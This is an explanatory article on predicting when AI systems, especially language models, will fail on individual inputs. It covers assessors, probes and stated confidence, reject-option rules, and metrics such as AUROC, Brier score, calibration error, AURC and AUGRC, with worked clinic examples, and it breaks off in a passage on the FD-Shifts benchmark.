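# Predicting when an AI system will fail: tasks, baselines and the limits of fixed datasets

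## What does it mean to predict a failure on a single input?

Failure prediction is the task of estimating whether a given AI system will get a particular input wrong. The problem dates to the 1950s, when designers of character-reading machines had to decide when a machine should leave a doubtful letter unidentified. Much recent work concerns language models, programs that write text one fragment (a token) at a time, because people now ask them questions for which a wrong answer is much worse than no answer.

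Suppose a clinic lets a language model answer medical questions but can send any question to a doctor instead. The model's average record looks good. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models from 2024 on 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing examination, and the best of them, OpenAI's GPT-4o, answered 89% correctly. That figure is of little use for deciding whether to send a particular question to a doctor. The clinic needs to know whether the model's answer to that question is correct, preferably before anybody acts on it.

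### The system, the label and the predictor

The input x is here the text of the question, and f is the system whose failures the clinic wants to predict. The system includes the trained model, the prompt around the question, the sampling settings (how random the choice of each token is) and any tools the model may call, since changing any of these can change which answers are wrong. Given x, the system produces an output y. A correctness function r(x, y) returns 1 if the output counts as right and 0 if it does not. For an exam question, r only has to compare a letter with the answer key; for free text, a second model or a human has to judge. The failure label is z = 1 − r(x, y), which is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success.

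A failure predictor g gives each input a score g(x) that should rise with the chance of success, so a low score indicates likely failure. To act on the score, the clinic picks a threshold τ. The system answers if g(x) ≥ τ, and otherwise the question goes to the doctor. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) sets up the problem for image classifiers in the same way and defines the failure label as a function of both the image and the classifier's trained parameters. Whether an input counts as a failure therefore depends on the system as well as the input. The weakest model in the medical study, Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini, answered 56.5% of questions correctly, so GPT-4o correctly answers many questions that Phi-3-Mini gets wrong, and a predictor built for one system may give misleading scores for the other.

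The predictor may be a separate model, usually called an assessor, that has learned from records of where the system succeeded and failed. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for such predictors, defines an assessor as a function from features of the input to a number between 0 and 1, which estimates P(z = 0 | x), the probability of success. A predictor can also be a reading of the system's internal activations, or the confidence the system states when asked.

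### Why a yes-or-no label becomes a success rate

Language models normally draw each token at random from a probability distribution, so the same question can get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. Bentegeac and colleagues turned the randomness down to zero, and one label per question served them well enough. In ordinary use the better quantity is the success rate s(x), the probability that the system answers x correctly when it runs repeatedly. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, estimate it by running the system K times and counting:

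ŝ(x) = (number of right answers among the K) / K

They took 50 samples per question from their smaller models but only 5 from a larger one, GPT-OSS-20B, because of the expense. If the true rate is 0.5, the standard error of an estimate from K samples is √(0.25/K), or about 0.07 with 50 samples and 0.22 with 5. With one sample, the estimate is the old label with 0 and 1 swapped.

Suppose a question has s(x) = 0.8, so the system fails on one run in five on average. A predictor that sees only the question cannot identify which runs will fail, so its ideal score is 0.8, even though a fifth of the outcomes will seem to contradict it. A predictor that also sees the answer should instead predict whether that particular answer is correct.

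The label also depends on how the system turns its samples into a final answer. Lugoloobi and colleagues distinguish majority voting, which selects the most frequent of K answers, from pass@K, which counts a success if any of the K answers is right. At a success rate of 0.4, a single attempt will probably fail, but five independent attempts will include at least one right answer with probability 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. Majority voting may still select the right answer if the wrong ones scatter over many values, but it will usually fail if they all repeat the same mistake.

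### When to predict, and from what evidence

The earliest time to predict a failure is before the system receives the input. The predictor then has only the question text and what it learned from past records, but the clinic avoids running the model on questions it will predictably fail. The baseline assessors of Pacchiardi and colleagues make their predictions at this point.

Once the system has read the question, but before it writes anything, a prediction can use its activations, the numbers its internal layers compute from the question. Lugoloobi and colleagues fit linear probes to them, which are weighted sums of the activations with weights chosen to match past successes and failures. One can also ask the model for its in-advance confidence, the estimate of success that a system gives before it attempts the task. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What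 They Are Capable Of?*, asked models for this estimate on each of 1,140 Python programming tasks and, separately, had them attempt the tasks. Some of the models can reason in hidden text before they reply, and the researchers set the allowance for hidden reasoning to zero for these models. Otherwise, a model could have solved the task in hidden text before giving its estimate.

Predictions can be made at many points during a long task. On software-repair tasks that allowed up to 70 tool calls (commands the model runs, files it opens), Barkan and colleagues requested a new estimate after every call. Predictions can also be made partway through a single reply. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a study of models that pass text through the same layers several times, uses the hidden states of a model that has begun to reason but has not yet stated its answer.

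Once a system has produced an answer, it can give after-the-fact confidence, an estimate of how likely that answer is to be correct. The predictor has the most evidence at this stage. It may use the answer, the probability that the model assigned to the answer's token, or the agreement among repeated samples. *Identifying Deprescribing Opportunities With Large Language Models in Older Adults*, a study of which medicines older patients might stop taking, sampled GPT-4o five times at high randomness and weighted each response's vote by its confidence.

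The information available to a predictor depends on the model's supplier as well as on when the prediction is made. Bentegeac and colleagues left out the Claude and Gemini models because, at the time, their interfaces did not return token probabilities. Greater access does not guarantee more information, however. A successful probe on activations does not by itself show that the model has privileged access, meaning information about its own success that an outside observer with the same inputs lacks. Showing that requires comparing the probe with such an observer. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, a second model, fine-tuned to read only the visible text, predicted about as well as the probe across questions, so much of what the probe picked up was also available in the text.

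### Three tasks that look similar

Forecasting average accuracy is a different problem. Researchers can use a model's size and training compute to estimate its accuracy on a whole benchmark, but even if their forecast of 89% is correct, the clinic still doesn't know which inputs the model will get wrong. Pacchiardi and colleagues illustrate the difference with two self-driving systems. One detects pedestrians reliably by day and fails often, and predictably, at night. The other performs better on average, but its failures follow no pattern. They judge the first safer because its driver knows when to take the wheel.

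Detecting unusual inputs comes closer to predicting failure, and researchers often treat the two as the same. They reason that systems fail under distribution shift, when inputs differ from the training data, so a detector of unusual inputs should catch the failures. Jaeger and colleagues object with the example of a classifier that tells apes from bears. A photograph of an ape breed absent from the training data is an outlier, but the classifier may still label it correctly, and it may mislabel an ordinary bear. The standard test for outlier detectors rewards a detector for accepting the ordinary bear even when the classifier gets it wrong. Jaeger and colleagues propose scoring every method against the failure label when the goal is to catch a classifier's mistakes. This seems right for the clinic's purposes, although outlier detection is still useful where there is no task and therefore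 no failure to predict.

Of these, checking a finished answer is the hardest to distinguish from failure prediction, because confidence estimates made after the system responds also use the answer. A verifier that runs a program against a set of tests returns the same verdict whoever wrote the program, whereas a failure predictor relies on signs that this particular system tends to fail on similar inputs. Pacchiardi and colleagues are stricter and do not let their assessors use the system's output at all, both to avoid generating answers that will predictably be wrong and to prevent persuasive wrong answers from misleading the assessors.

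### Calibration and discrimination

A predictor can be good in two separate ways. It is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies; for example, the system should get 80% of the inputs that score 0.8 right. It discriminates well if it ranks the inputs the system gets right above those it gets wrong. Researchers usually measure discrimination by AUROC, the probability that a random success scores above a random failure, which is 0.5 for chance and 1 for a perfect ranking.

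GPT-4o gets 89% of the exam questions right, so a predictor that gives every question a score of 0.89 is perfectly calibrated. It is also useless for choosing which questions to send to the doctor, because any threshold sends either all of them or none. A second predictor could give 0.99 to every question GPT-4o will get right and 0.98 to every question it will get wrong. Its scores are badly calibrated, since GPT-4o fails every question scored 0.98, but a threshold of 0.985 separates the two groups perfectly. With some labelled examples, the second predictor's scores can be rescaled to correct their calibration. Rescaling can't help the first predictor tell questions apart, because it gives them all the same score.

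Real predictors show milder versions of both. The confidence GPT-4o stated on the medical questions had a calibration error below 10%, but its AUROC was only 0.70 (0.68 in the paper's abstract). The probability of its answer token had an AUROC of 0.87. GPT-4o gets 11 out of 100 questions wrong. A rough calculation from the published error rates suggests that, with the best threshold on stated confidence, the clinic would send about 38 of the 100 questions to the doctor and catch 8 of the 11 errors. With token probability, it would send about 28 and catch between 9 and 10. Barkan and colleagues found the opposite imbalance on programming tasks, where every model overestimated its success rate but most still ranked the tasks better than chance. GPT-3.5 had both problems on the medical questions. It typically stated a confidence of 100 out of 100, was right about 60% of the time, and ranked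 its answers almost at random.

### Acting on the prediction: Chow's reject option

The simplest use of a low score is to reject, that is, to withhold the system's answer. C. K. Chow, an engineer at IBM, worked out when to do this. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a right answer 0 and a rejection c. If p is the probability of the most likely class, the expected loss from answering is 1 − p, so the classifier should reject whenever p ≤ 1 − c. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the rule in this form. If a wrong answer does the clinic twenty times the harm of a consultation, c is 0.05 and the model should answer only when p exceeds 0.95.

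The clinic often can't say how much loss to assign to a rejection. It might instead set a maximum selective risk (the error rate among accepted inputs) and maximize coverage (the share of inputs it accepts), or fix the coverage and minimize the risk. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove that these two formulations and the one that assigns a loss to rejection all lead to the same kind of strategy: accept inputs whose expected loss is below a threshold, reject those above it, and, if necessary, accept those exactly on it with a set probability. A score that ranks inputs correctly is therefore enough, provided the clinic can set the threshold from data. Chow's rule needs actual probabilities because its threshold is calculated directly from the assigned losses. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that his rule no longer gives the best trade-off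 when the estimated probabilities contain errors. For example, an overconfident model might give a probability of 0.97 when the true value is 0.8, so the rule accepts an input it should reject. The paper proposes separate thresholds for different classes.

An input that a model rejects still has to be handled some other way. *Learning with Rejection* counts further medical tests, or passing a caller to a human agent, among the costs of abstaining. The input can also go to another model. Lugoloobi and colleagues used their probes to route mathematics problems among several models, and on one benchmark matched the best single model at up to 70% lower cost.

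The clinic cannot tell from a low score which of these fallbacks to choose, and Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, found that models often disagree about this choice. They showed versions of Qwen, Gemini and GPT a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the evidence in each of 50 synthetic patient cases. Each time, the models could diagnose, ask for one more item of evidence or defer to a clinician. At least two models chose differently in 137 of the 200 situations. These differences are not necessarily mistakes, because each model has its own success rate on a given case. But Qwen asked for more evidence in half of the cases where it already had all of it, which suggests that it could not distinguish missing evidence from a hard case, though the models had not been told how much evidence remained.

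Since Chow, work on predicting individual failures has moved from character recognizers to neural classifiers and then to language models. Chow's *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (1957) treated character recognition as a statistical decision problem, and his *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) showed how to compute the error rate directly from how rejections vary with the threshold. Hellman and Raviv's *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* built on his rule the same year. Neural classifiers made the problem harder in practice because their probabilities are only estimates. In 2017, Hendrycks and Gimpel tested how well a network's maximum softmax probability, the probability it gives to its chosen class, separates its right answers from its wrong ones, and Geifman and El-Yaniv showed how to fit a rejection threshold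 to a trained network. With language models, the prediction could be made before the model answered. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues trained models to estimate whether they would succeed on a question without reference to any particular answer. According to Pacchiardi and colleagues, these estimates were satisfactory on familiar tasks but less reliable on new ones.

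## How is a failure predictor scored?

Suppose the clinic tests a failure predictor on ten exam questions before the language model answers them. The predictor puts the model's chances of success at 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.75, 0.70, 0.60, 0.55, 0.40 and 0.20. The model then gets the third, seventh and tenth questions wrong, so its success rate is 70%. Ten questions are enough to work out each common metric by hand, but far too few to judge a real predictor.

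### Ranking: AUROC

AUROC is the fraction of pairs ordered correctly when every question the model got right is paired with every question it got wrong. A pair is ordered correctly if the question the model got right has the higher score, and a tie counts as half. Here, seven successes and three failures make 21 pairs. The failures are the third, seventh and tenth questions, and two, five and seven successes have higher scores than them, respectively. The predictor therefore orders 14 of the 21 pairs correctly, which gives an AUROC of 0.67.

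AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Squaring all of them would turn 0.95 into 0.90 and 0.20 into 0.04 but leave AUROC at 0.67.

### Probabilities: the Brier score and its relatives

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted chance and the outcome, where v is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

BS = (1/n) Σ (g(xᵢ) − vᵢ)²

The first question adds (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025 to the sum. The predictor scored the third question at 0.85, but the system failed, so that question adds (0.85 − 0)² = 0.7225, more than a third of the total of 1.89. Dividing the total by ten gives a Brier score of 0.189.

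A Brier score of 0.189 is hard to interpret without a baseline. A predictor that always gave a probability of 0.7 would score 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. The Brier skill score is the fractional improvement over that baseline, 1 − 0.189/0.21 = 0.10, which means the predictor's squared error is a tenth lower. The comparison unfairly favors the constant predictor, because it uses the success rate on the test questions themselves, which the clinic would not know beforehand.

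A perfect Brier score is 0, but a predictor normally can't reach it when the model's answers vary from run to run. Even if the ten scores were exactly the model's success rates p, the expected Brier score would be the average of p(1 − p), or 0.171. The predictor's 0.189 is close to that, so its modest skill score may be due as much to chance in the model's answers as to bad predictions.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also report Winkler's score, a version of the Brier score designed for comparing predictors of different systems. For each question, it is the reduction in squared error relative to always predicting the system's accuracy c, divided by the largest reduction possible for a prediction on the same side of c. That maximum is (1 − c)² for predictions above c and c² otherwise. A perfect predictor averages 1 and the constant predictor averages 0. In the example, c is 0.7, so a prediction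 above 0.7 can reduce the squared error by at most 0.09. The confident mistake on the third question therefore scores (0.49 − 0.7225)/0.09 = −2.58, and the average over the ten questions is only 0.054.

### Calibration error and its bins

Expected calibration error measures calibration alone. The usual procedure, which Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan (2023), in *Empirical Optimal Risk to Quantify Model Trustworthiness for Failure Detection*, also follow, is to sort the predictions into bins by score, take the gap between the average score and the success rate in each bin, and average the gaps, giving each bin a weight proportional to the number of predictions in it:

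ECE = Σ_b (n_b/n) |success rate in b − average score in b|

The error depends heavily on how the scores are binned. With all ten questions in one bin, the average score is 0.67 and the success rate is 0.70, so the error is the gap between them, 0.03. Two bins of five questions each give gaps of 0.05 and 0.11, which average 0.08. With a separate bin for each question, the error is 0.36. Ao and colleagues use 15 bins. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, also uses 15 and specifies that they have equal width. Fifteen equal-width bins give an error of either 0.27 or 0.32 here, depending only on whether a score exactly on a boundary goes into the bin below or above.

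Wide bins hide errors because overconfidence on some questions cancels underconfidence on others. If a bin is so narrow that it holds only one question, its success rate can only be 0 or 1, so a prediction of 0.7 looks wrong even when it is the correct probability. With ten bins, the predictor's calibration error was 0.36, but it would have averaged 0.34 even if all ten scores had been exactly right. A larger test set reduces this problem, but bins with few predictions remain noisy, and calibration errors from two papers are hard to compare unless both used the same bins.

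### Risk and coverage

The clinic mostly wants to know how many wrong answers it will accept if it uses the model's answers to the highest-scoring questions and sends the rest to a doctor. In the table, the threshold for accepting answers drops one question at a time.

| Coverage | Lowest accepted score | Model's answer to that question | Failures accepted | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
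| 10% | 0.95 | right | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.90 | right | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.85 | wrong | 1 | 0.33 |
| 40% | 0.80 | right | 1 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.75 | right | 1 | 0.20 |
| 60% | 0.70 | right | 1 | 0.17 |
| 70% | 0.60 | wrong | 2 | 0.29 |
| 80% | 0.55 | right | 2 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.40 | right | 2 | 0.22 |
| 100% | 0.20 | wrong | 3 | 0.30 |

Plotting the last column against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. The curve does not always rise steadily. A clinic that accepted only the top three answers would have a higher error rate than one that accepted all ten.

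The area under this curve, AURC, is the most common summary. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) defines it for a finite test set as the plain average of the selective risks, which here is 2.008/10, or about 0.20. Lower is better. Random scores have an expected risk of 0.30 at every coverage, so their expected area is also 0.30. The best possible order puts all three failures last, so the risk is 0 up to 70% coverage, then 1/8, 2/9 and 3/10, and the area is about 0.065.

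The excess area is the actual area minus the best area, 0.201 − 0.065 = 0.136. *When should we trust the annotation?*, a 2026 study of software that identifies molecules, divides this excess by the difference between the random and best areas. On this scale, the best order gets 0 and random scores get 1 on average. The predictor gets 0.136/0.235 = 0.58.

Some of the excess comes from sources other than the predictor. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) divides the distance from the best curve into five parts: outcomes that nobody could have predicted, the limits of the classifier, errors in ranking, the small size of the test set, and a remainder that includes distribution shift. In the paper's experiments, a standard method of rescaling a classifier's probabilities improved calibration but not ranking, so it did little to reduce that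 distance.

Published areas are not always comparable, because papers compute them differently. One difference is the range of coverage they average over. In the ten-question example, stopping at 60% coverage would lower the area from 0.20 to 0.16. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) tried to reproduce an earlier result on 300 problems, but the original paper did not state its range. Two of the original's signals had the same area, as they would if the averaging stopped at 73.7% coverage. But the original reported an area of 0.068 for a perfect ranking, which would score only about 0.01 over that range. The reproduction therefore computed the area with and without that cutoff. The area can also depend on the order in which questions with tied scores happen to appear, a particular problem when a model states its confidence in round numbers. *ShiftGuard* avoids this by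 taking the expected risk over random orders of the tied examples.

Ao and colleagues think the averaging should leave out low coverage, since few users would discard more than half of their data. They count only the part of the excess area where coverage exceeds the system's accuracy, which is 70% here. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the image classifiers ViT and Swin had excess areas of 0.025 and 0.041, but with low coverage left out both came to about 0.0065. They also say that a perfectly calibrated model would make no errors when coverage is below its accuracy. This is wrong, since a constant prediction of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated on the ten questions but does not separate right answers from wrong ones.

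Some researchers instead plot accuracy against the share of questions rejected. This accuracy-rejection curve contains the same information, and the area under it is 1 minus the area under the previous curve, or 0.80. Pacchiardi and colleagues use it to find the largest share of inputs that the system can accept within a fixed error tolerance. At a tolerance of 20%, the clinic can accept six of the ten questions, because one failure in six is 17% and no larger group stays within the limit. At 10%, it can accept only two, because the system gets the third question wrong despite its high score.

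### What changes when the system changes

Most of these scores, all computed for one system, are harder to interpret when comparing two. AUROC is the easiest to compare across systems, because its values for chance and for a perfect ranking don't depend on how often the system fails. For the same reason, it can improve while the system gets worse. If the model answers two more questions, scored 0.10 and 0.05, and gets both wrong, all 14 new pairs are in the right order. AUROC then rises from 0.67 to 28/35, or 0.80, while accuracy falls from 70% to 58%. Jaeger and colleagues warn about this in comparisons of image classifiers, because some methods of producing confidence scores also change the classifier. A method that harms accuracy by adding easily detected failures may then seem better at detecting failures.

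AUROC also doesn't measure how many false alarms the clinic will get. Suppose a threshold catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of successes. If the model fails on 300 of 1,000 questions, the doctor receives 240 real failures and 70 false alarms. If it fails on only 10, the doctor receives 8 real failures and 99 false alarms. The predictor's AUROC can be the same in both cases. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects AUROC for this reason in tasks where the proportion of false detections must be controlled.

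The Brier score depends on the failure rate. For a system with accuracy q, always predicting q gives a score of q(1 − q). Always predicting 0.89 for GPT-4o on the medical questions would score 0.098, about half the ten-question predictor's 0.189. The skill score and Winkler's score correct for this by giving the constant prediction a score of zero.

The risk-coverage area favours accurate systems even more directly. A system that fails on 3% of inputs gets an area of about 0.03 with random scores, while the ten-question system couldn't get below 0.065 even with a perfect predictor. Jaeger and colleagues want a metric that measures the system and the predictor together. That is reasonable for choosing a complete product but misleading for finding the better predictor.

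Researchers often use the excess area to remove the effect of accuracy. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, make it their main metric for a new predictor of image-classifier failures and describe it as comparable across classifiers of different accuracy. But the excess area still depends on accuracy. Random scores have an expected excess area of 0.30 − 0.065 = 0.235 with three failures in ten questions and 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09 with one failure in ten, although they are equally useless in both cases. Dividing the excess area by the difference between the random and best areas, as *When should we trust the annotation?* does, gives 1 in both cases. The dependence on accuracy doesn't undermine Shin and Kim's main comparison, because they compare their method with maximum softmax probability on the same classifier each time.

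In the extreme case, a system always fails, and a predictor that gives every question a score of 0 has a perfect Brier score and calibration error, both 0. AUROC is undefined because there are no successes to compare with the failures. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that this system would win a contest judged only on predictions, which is why PredictaBoard ranks each system together with its predictor. The accuracy-rejection curve does show that the system is useless, since the clinic can accept none of its answers at any tolerance below 100%.

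### Generalized risk

In a 2022 paper, Jaeger and colleagues recommended the risk-coverage area. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that this measure gives far too much weight to a few confident failures. Three of the 2022 paper's four authors also co-wrote the 2024 paper.

Among the ten questions, the failure in third place raises the selective risk at every coverage from 30% upward, so it contributes (1/3 + 1/4 + … + 1/10)/10 = 0.143 to the area, or 71% of the total. The failure in seventh place contributes 0.048 and the one in tenth place 0.010. Moving a failure from first place to second would reduce the area by 0.1, whereas moving one from ninth to tenth would reduce it by only 0.011.

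As a result, AUROC and the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) can rank two predictors differently. A second predictor that ranked the three failures fifth, sixth and seventh would order only 12 of the 21 pairs correctly, giving it an AUROC of 0.57, against 0.67 for the first. But its AURC would be 0.197, slightly better (lower) than the first predictor's 0.201.

Traub and colleagues trace the problem to selective risk itself, which is P(z = 1 | g(x) ≥ τ), the chance of failure given that the clinic has accepted the answer. They consider this the right figure for a patient whose answer has already passed the threshold. Before anybody has chosen a threshold, they would rather ask how likely a newly arrived question is to get a wrong answer that no doctor checks. They call this the generalized risk:

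P(z = 1 and g(x) ≥ τ)

In practice, the generalized risk is the number of accepted failures divided by the number of all questions, rather than the number of accepted ones. If there are ten questions and the top-ranked answer is wrong, the selective risk at 10% coverage is 100%, while the generalized risk is 10%.

For the original predictor, the generalized risk is 0 at 10% and 20% coverage, 0.1 from 30% to 60%, 0.2 from 70% to 90% and 0.3 at full coverage. The area under the line through these points, AUGRC, is 0.115. Traub and colleagues also derive it from AUROC and accuracy:

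AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + ½(1 − acc)²

With an AUROC of 0.67 and an accuracy of 0.7, the formula gives 0.070 + 0.045 = 0.115. The 0.070 comes from pairs in the wrong order, and the 0.045 would remain even with perfect ordering because the system still makes mistakes. The rival predictor gets 0.135, so it now ranks behind, as its AUROC would suggest. For GPT-4o on the medical questions, the formula gives about 0.019 with token probability and 0.035 with stated confidence. Averaged over all thresholds, that is roughly 2 unchecked wrong answers per 100 questions with token probability and 3 to 4 with stated confidence.

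The choice of metric affects published rankings of methods. Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, and replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three methods on five of the six. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, one method scored better on AURC than a competitor despite lower accuracy and a poorer confidence ranking, because a few of the competitor's 446 failures had very high confidence. Many of the images behind such failures were ambiguous or wrongly labelled, so AURC may also magnify the effect of label errors.

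These results show that the two metrics disagree, but not that AUGRC is always more reliable. A clinic that accepts only 40% of questions would have no errors with the rival predictor and one in four with the original. Unlike AUGRC, AURC gives more weight to low coverage, where this clinic operates. Traub and colleagues' argument is stronger for a general benchmark, whose designers don't know where users will set their thresholds.

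However, AUGRC adds nothing to AUROC in a comparison of two predictors for the same system. The system's accuracy is the same for both, so by the formula their AUGRC can differ only if their AUROC does. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a study of rare-disease diagnosis, makes this point and therefore does not treat AUGRC as independent support for its AUROC results.

### Matching the metric to the decision

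A clinic that has set a maximum error rate should compare predictors by the share of questions each lets it accept at that rate. If the limit is the doctors' time, and they can take only 40 questions in 100, it should compare selective risk at 60% coverage. Choosing by the area under a curve can select the wrong predictor for either purpose. At a 10% tolerance, the rival predictor lets the clinic accept 40% of the questions and the original 20%, but at a 20% tolerance the rival lets it accept 50% and the original 60%. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) reports a similar disagreement in one of its experiments on image classifiers.

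Researchers comparing predictors for one system, with no particular threshold in mind, can use AUROC. If the systems differ as well, AUGRC is a sensible single number, though reporting accuracy and AUROC beside it helps readers see which of the two improved. When failures are rare, the share of flagged questions that are failures gives the clinic a better measure of the doctors' workload than any of these metrics. Areas under curves are all unreliable on small test sets, so *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026), which has only 917 images, reports AURC for each part of its data as well as for the whole.

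Some decision rules, such as Chow's rule, need the actual probabilities, and a router may need them to compare models' chances of success. The Brier score and calibration error are useful here if the scores are meant as probabilities. Neither can replace a ranking metric. According to the Pap smear study, papers on calibration seldom report risk and coverage, and papers on rejection seldom check whether the probabilities are accurate.

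None of these metrics, as researchers normally compute them, takes account of the fact that some mistakes do more harm than others. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, give a right answer a value of 1, a wrong answer to question i a loss of Lᵢ, and a needless refusal a loss of C. Answering has the expected value p − (1 − p)Lᵢ and refusing has the value −C, so the system should answer when

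p ≥ (Lᵢ − C)/(1 + Lᵢ)

With C at 2, the clinic lets the model answer a question only if the probability that it is correct is at least 0.857 when a wrong answer carries a loss of 20, or 0.5 when the loss is 5. If the third of the ten questions concerned a dangerous drug dose and carried the loss of 20, the clinic would send it to the doctor, because its score of 0.85 is just below 0.857. If the loss were 5, the clinic would let the model answer.

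Lei and colleagues applied these losses to 20 models and 15,000 questions, half of which called for a refusal. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 75% of the answerable questions and GPT-5 61%, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly lower on their measure of utility (0.730 against 0.735) because it refused fewer of the questions it should have refused. The losses are less certain than the formula because language models assigned them, by judging which questions in a group of four would do the most and least harm if answered badly, and people checked only some of them. The main comparison used each model's decision to answer or refuse, not a graded confidence score, so it tests the models' caution more than their ability to rank their own mistakes.

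## Which simple baselines must a failure predictor beat?

An AUROC of 0.75 means little without knowing what a simpler score achieves on the same questions. GPT-4o's token probability reached 0.87 on the medical exam without any extra training, so the clinic would gain nothing from a predictor that also needs the model's answer and reaches only 0.75. The baselines below are ordered roughly from least to most information used. Baselines that use more information are usually harder to beat, although human predictions, which come last, have sometimes been worse than a constant prediction.

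### A constant

The weakest baseline gives every question the same score, the system's average accuracy on past records. A predictor that beats it has found some pattern in the failures. Pacchiardi and colleagues paired 41 language models with 12 assessors each, and most of the 492 pairs did only slightly better or worse than a constant or random score.

A constant policy, such as always trusting the model, can be a strong baseline when errors and reviews have different costs. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained a predictor to decide when a human should check a language model's content-moderation decisions. They estimated that a review costs 0.64 times as much as a missed error, so a review saves money only if the chance of an error exceeds 64%. Their video test set contained 45 errors. Always trusting the model would miss all of them at a total cost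 of $42, or about $0.93 each, which puts the cost of a review at about $0.60.

For GPT-4o-mini, the predictor sent 80 videos to reviewers. At $0.60 each, the reviews cost $48, so reviewing nothing would have been cheaper. Bachar and colleagues report a cost of $22 because their formula also subtracts the loss avoided on each error a reviewer catches. This counts the saving twice, since the cost of missed errors already excludes caught ones.

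### Surface features

Another simple baseline predicts success from the question's length, subject and individual words. On an exam that mixes easy and hard subjects, a predictor can beat a constant by learning which subjects the system is bad at. Researchers can check for this by computing AUROC separately within each subject. A predictor that uses only the subject gives every question in a subject the same score, so its AUROC there is 0.5. A predictor that beats a regression on subject and length can distinguish between questions that are similar in both, which the clinic needs if most of its questions are about the same few diseases.

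More elaborate descriptions of the text do not always help. Pacchiardi and colleagues tested some assessors that used n-grams, which are counts of short word sequences, and others that used OpenAI embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Neither was consistently better across the 41 models.

### The system's own output probability

A neural classifier computes a number z_k, called a logit, for each possible class k. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, and the maximum softmax probability is the largest of them:

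p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

MSP(x) = max_k p_k

With logits of 5, 3 and 1, the maximum softmax probability is 0.87, and raising the largest logit to 6 increases it to 0.95. Because the exponential grows fast, small changes in the logits can make a classifier look very confident. For a language model answering a multiple-choice question, the equivalent score is the probability it assigns to the letter it chose.

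Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed this score as a baseline and tested it on images, text and speech. They trained ordinary classifiers for each task and measured how well the score separated right answers from wrong ones. The table gives some of the results.

| Task | Error rate | AUROC | Average probability on wrong answers |
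|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.7% | 0.97 | 86% |
| Small photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 5.0% | 0.93 | 80% |
| Small photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 20.7% | 0.87 | 66% |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 11.9% | 0.82 | 74% |
| Newsgroup posts, by subject | 7.3% | 0.89 | 53% |
| Parts of speech in newspaper text | 3.7% | 0.96 | 71% |
| Parts of speech in tweets | 12.6% | 0.89 | 69% |

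The probabilities were badly calibrated, since the digit classifier's confidence averaged 86% when it was wrong and 91% on images of random noise. But right answers usually had even higher probabilities, so the probabilities still separated right answers from wrong ones well. Hendrycks and Gimpel also measured precision, the share of flagged inputs that are real errors. Averaged over thresholds, precision was 48% for the digit classifier's errors, compared with 1.7% for random flags, so about half the flags were false alarms despite an AUROC of 0.97.

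Hendrycks and Gimpel, who proposed maximum softmax probability as a baseline, expected later work to surpass it. Their own method, which also checks how well a network can reconstruct its input, did so on some tasks. A predictor that beats this baseline uses evidence of failure that the system's final probability does not reflect. A predictor that works before the system runs can still be useful even if it does not beat the baseline.

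### FD-Shifts

By 2022, researchers in four separate fields had developed many confidence scores that were more elaborate, but had seldom compared the scores with each other. Jaeger and colleagues built a benchmark called FD-Shifts to compare them. They tested scores computed directly from the classifier's output, including maximum softmax probability, the entropy of the probabilities (how evenly they are spread) and the largest logit. They also tested Monte Carlo dropout, which involved running the classifier 50 times, each time with a random selection of its units switched off, and averaging the outputs.

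Three of the competing methods require extra training. ConfidNet adds a network that estimates the probability the classifier gives to the true class. DeepGamblers trains the classifier with an additional output for abstaining, and a method by DeVries and Taylor trains it to produce a separate confidence value. The last method, Mahalanobis distance, comes from outlier detection and measures how far an image's internal features are from those of typical training images.

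The six image collections were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, street-view house numbers (SVHN), wildlife photographs from automatic cameras (iWildCam), microscope slides of tissue (CAMELYON) and a collection of everyday categories with many subtypes (BREEDS). Jaeger and colleagues tested each classifier on images like its training data and on several kinds of distribution shift:

- In a subclass shift, the image shows a new variety of a known class, such as an unfamiliar breed of ape.
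- In a corruption shift, the image is blurred, noisy or otherwise degraded. There were 15 kinds of corruption at five intensities.
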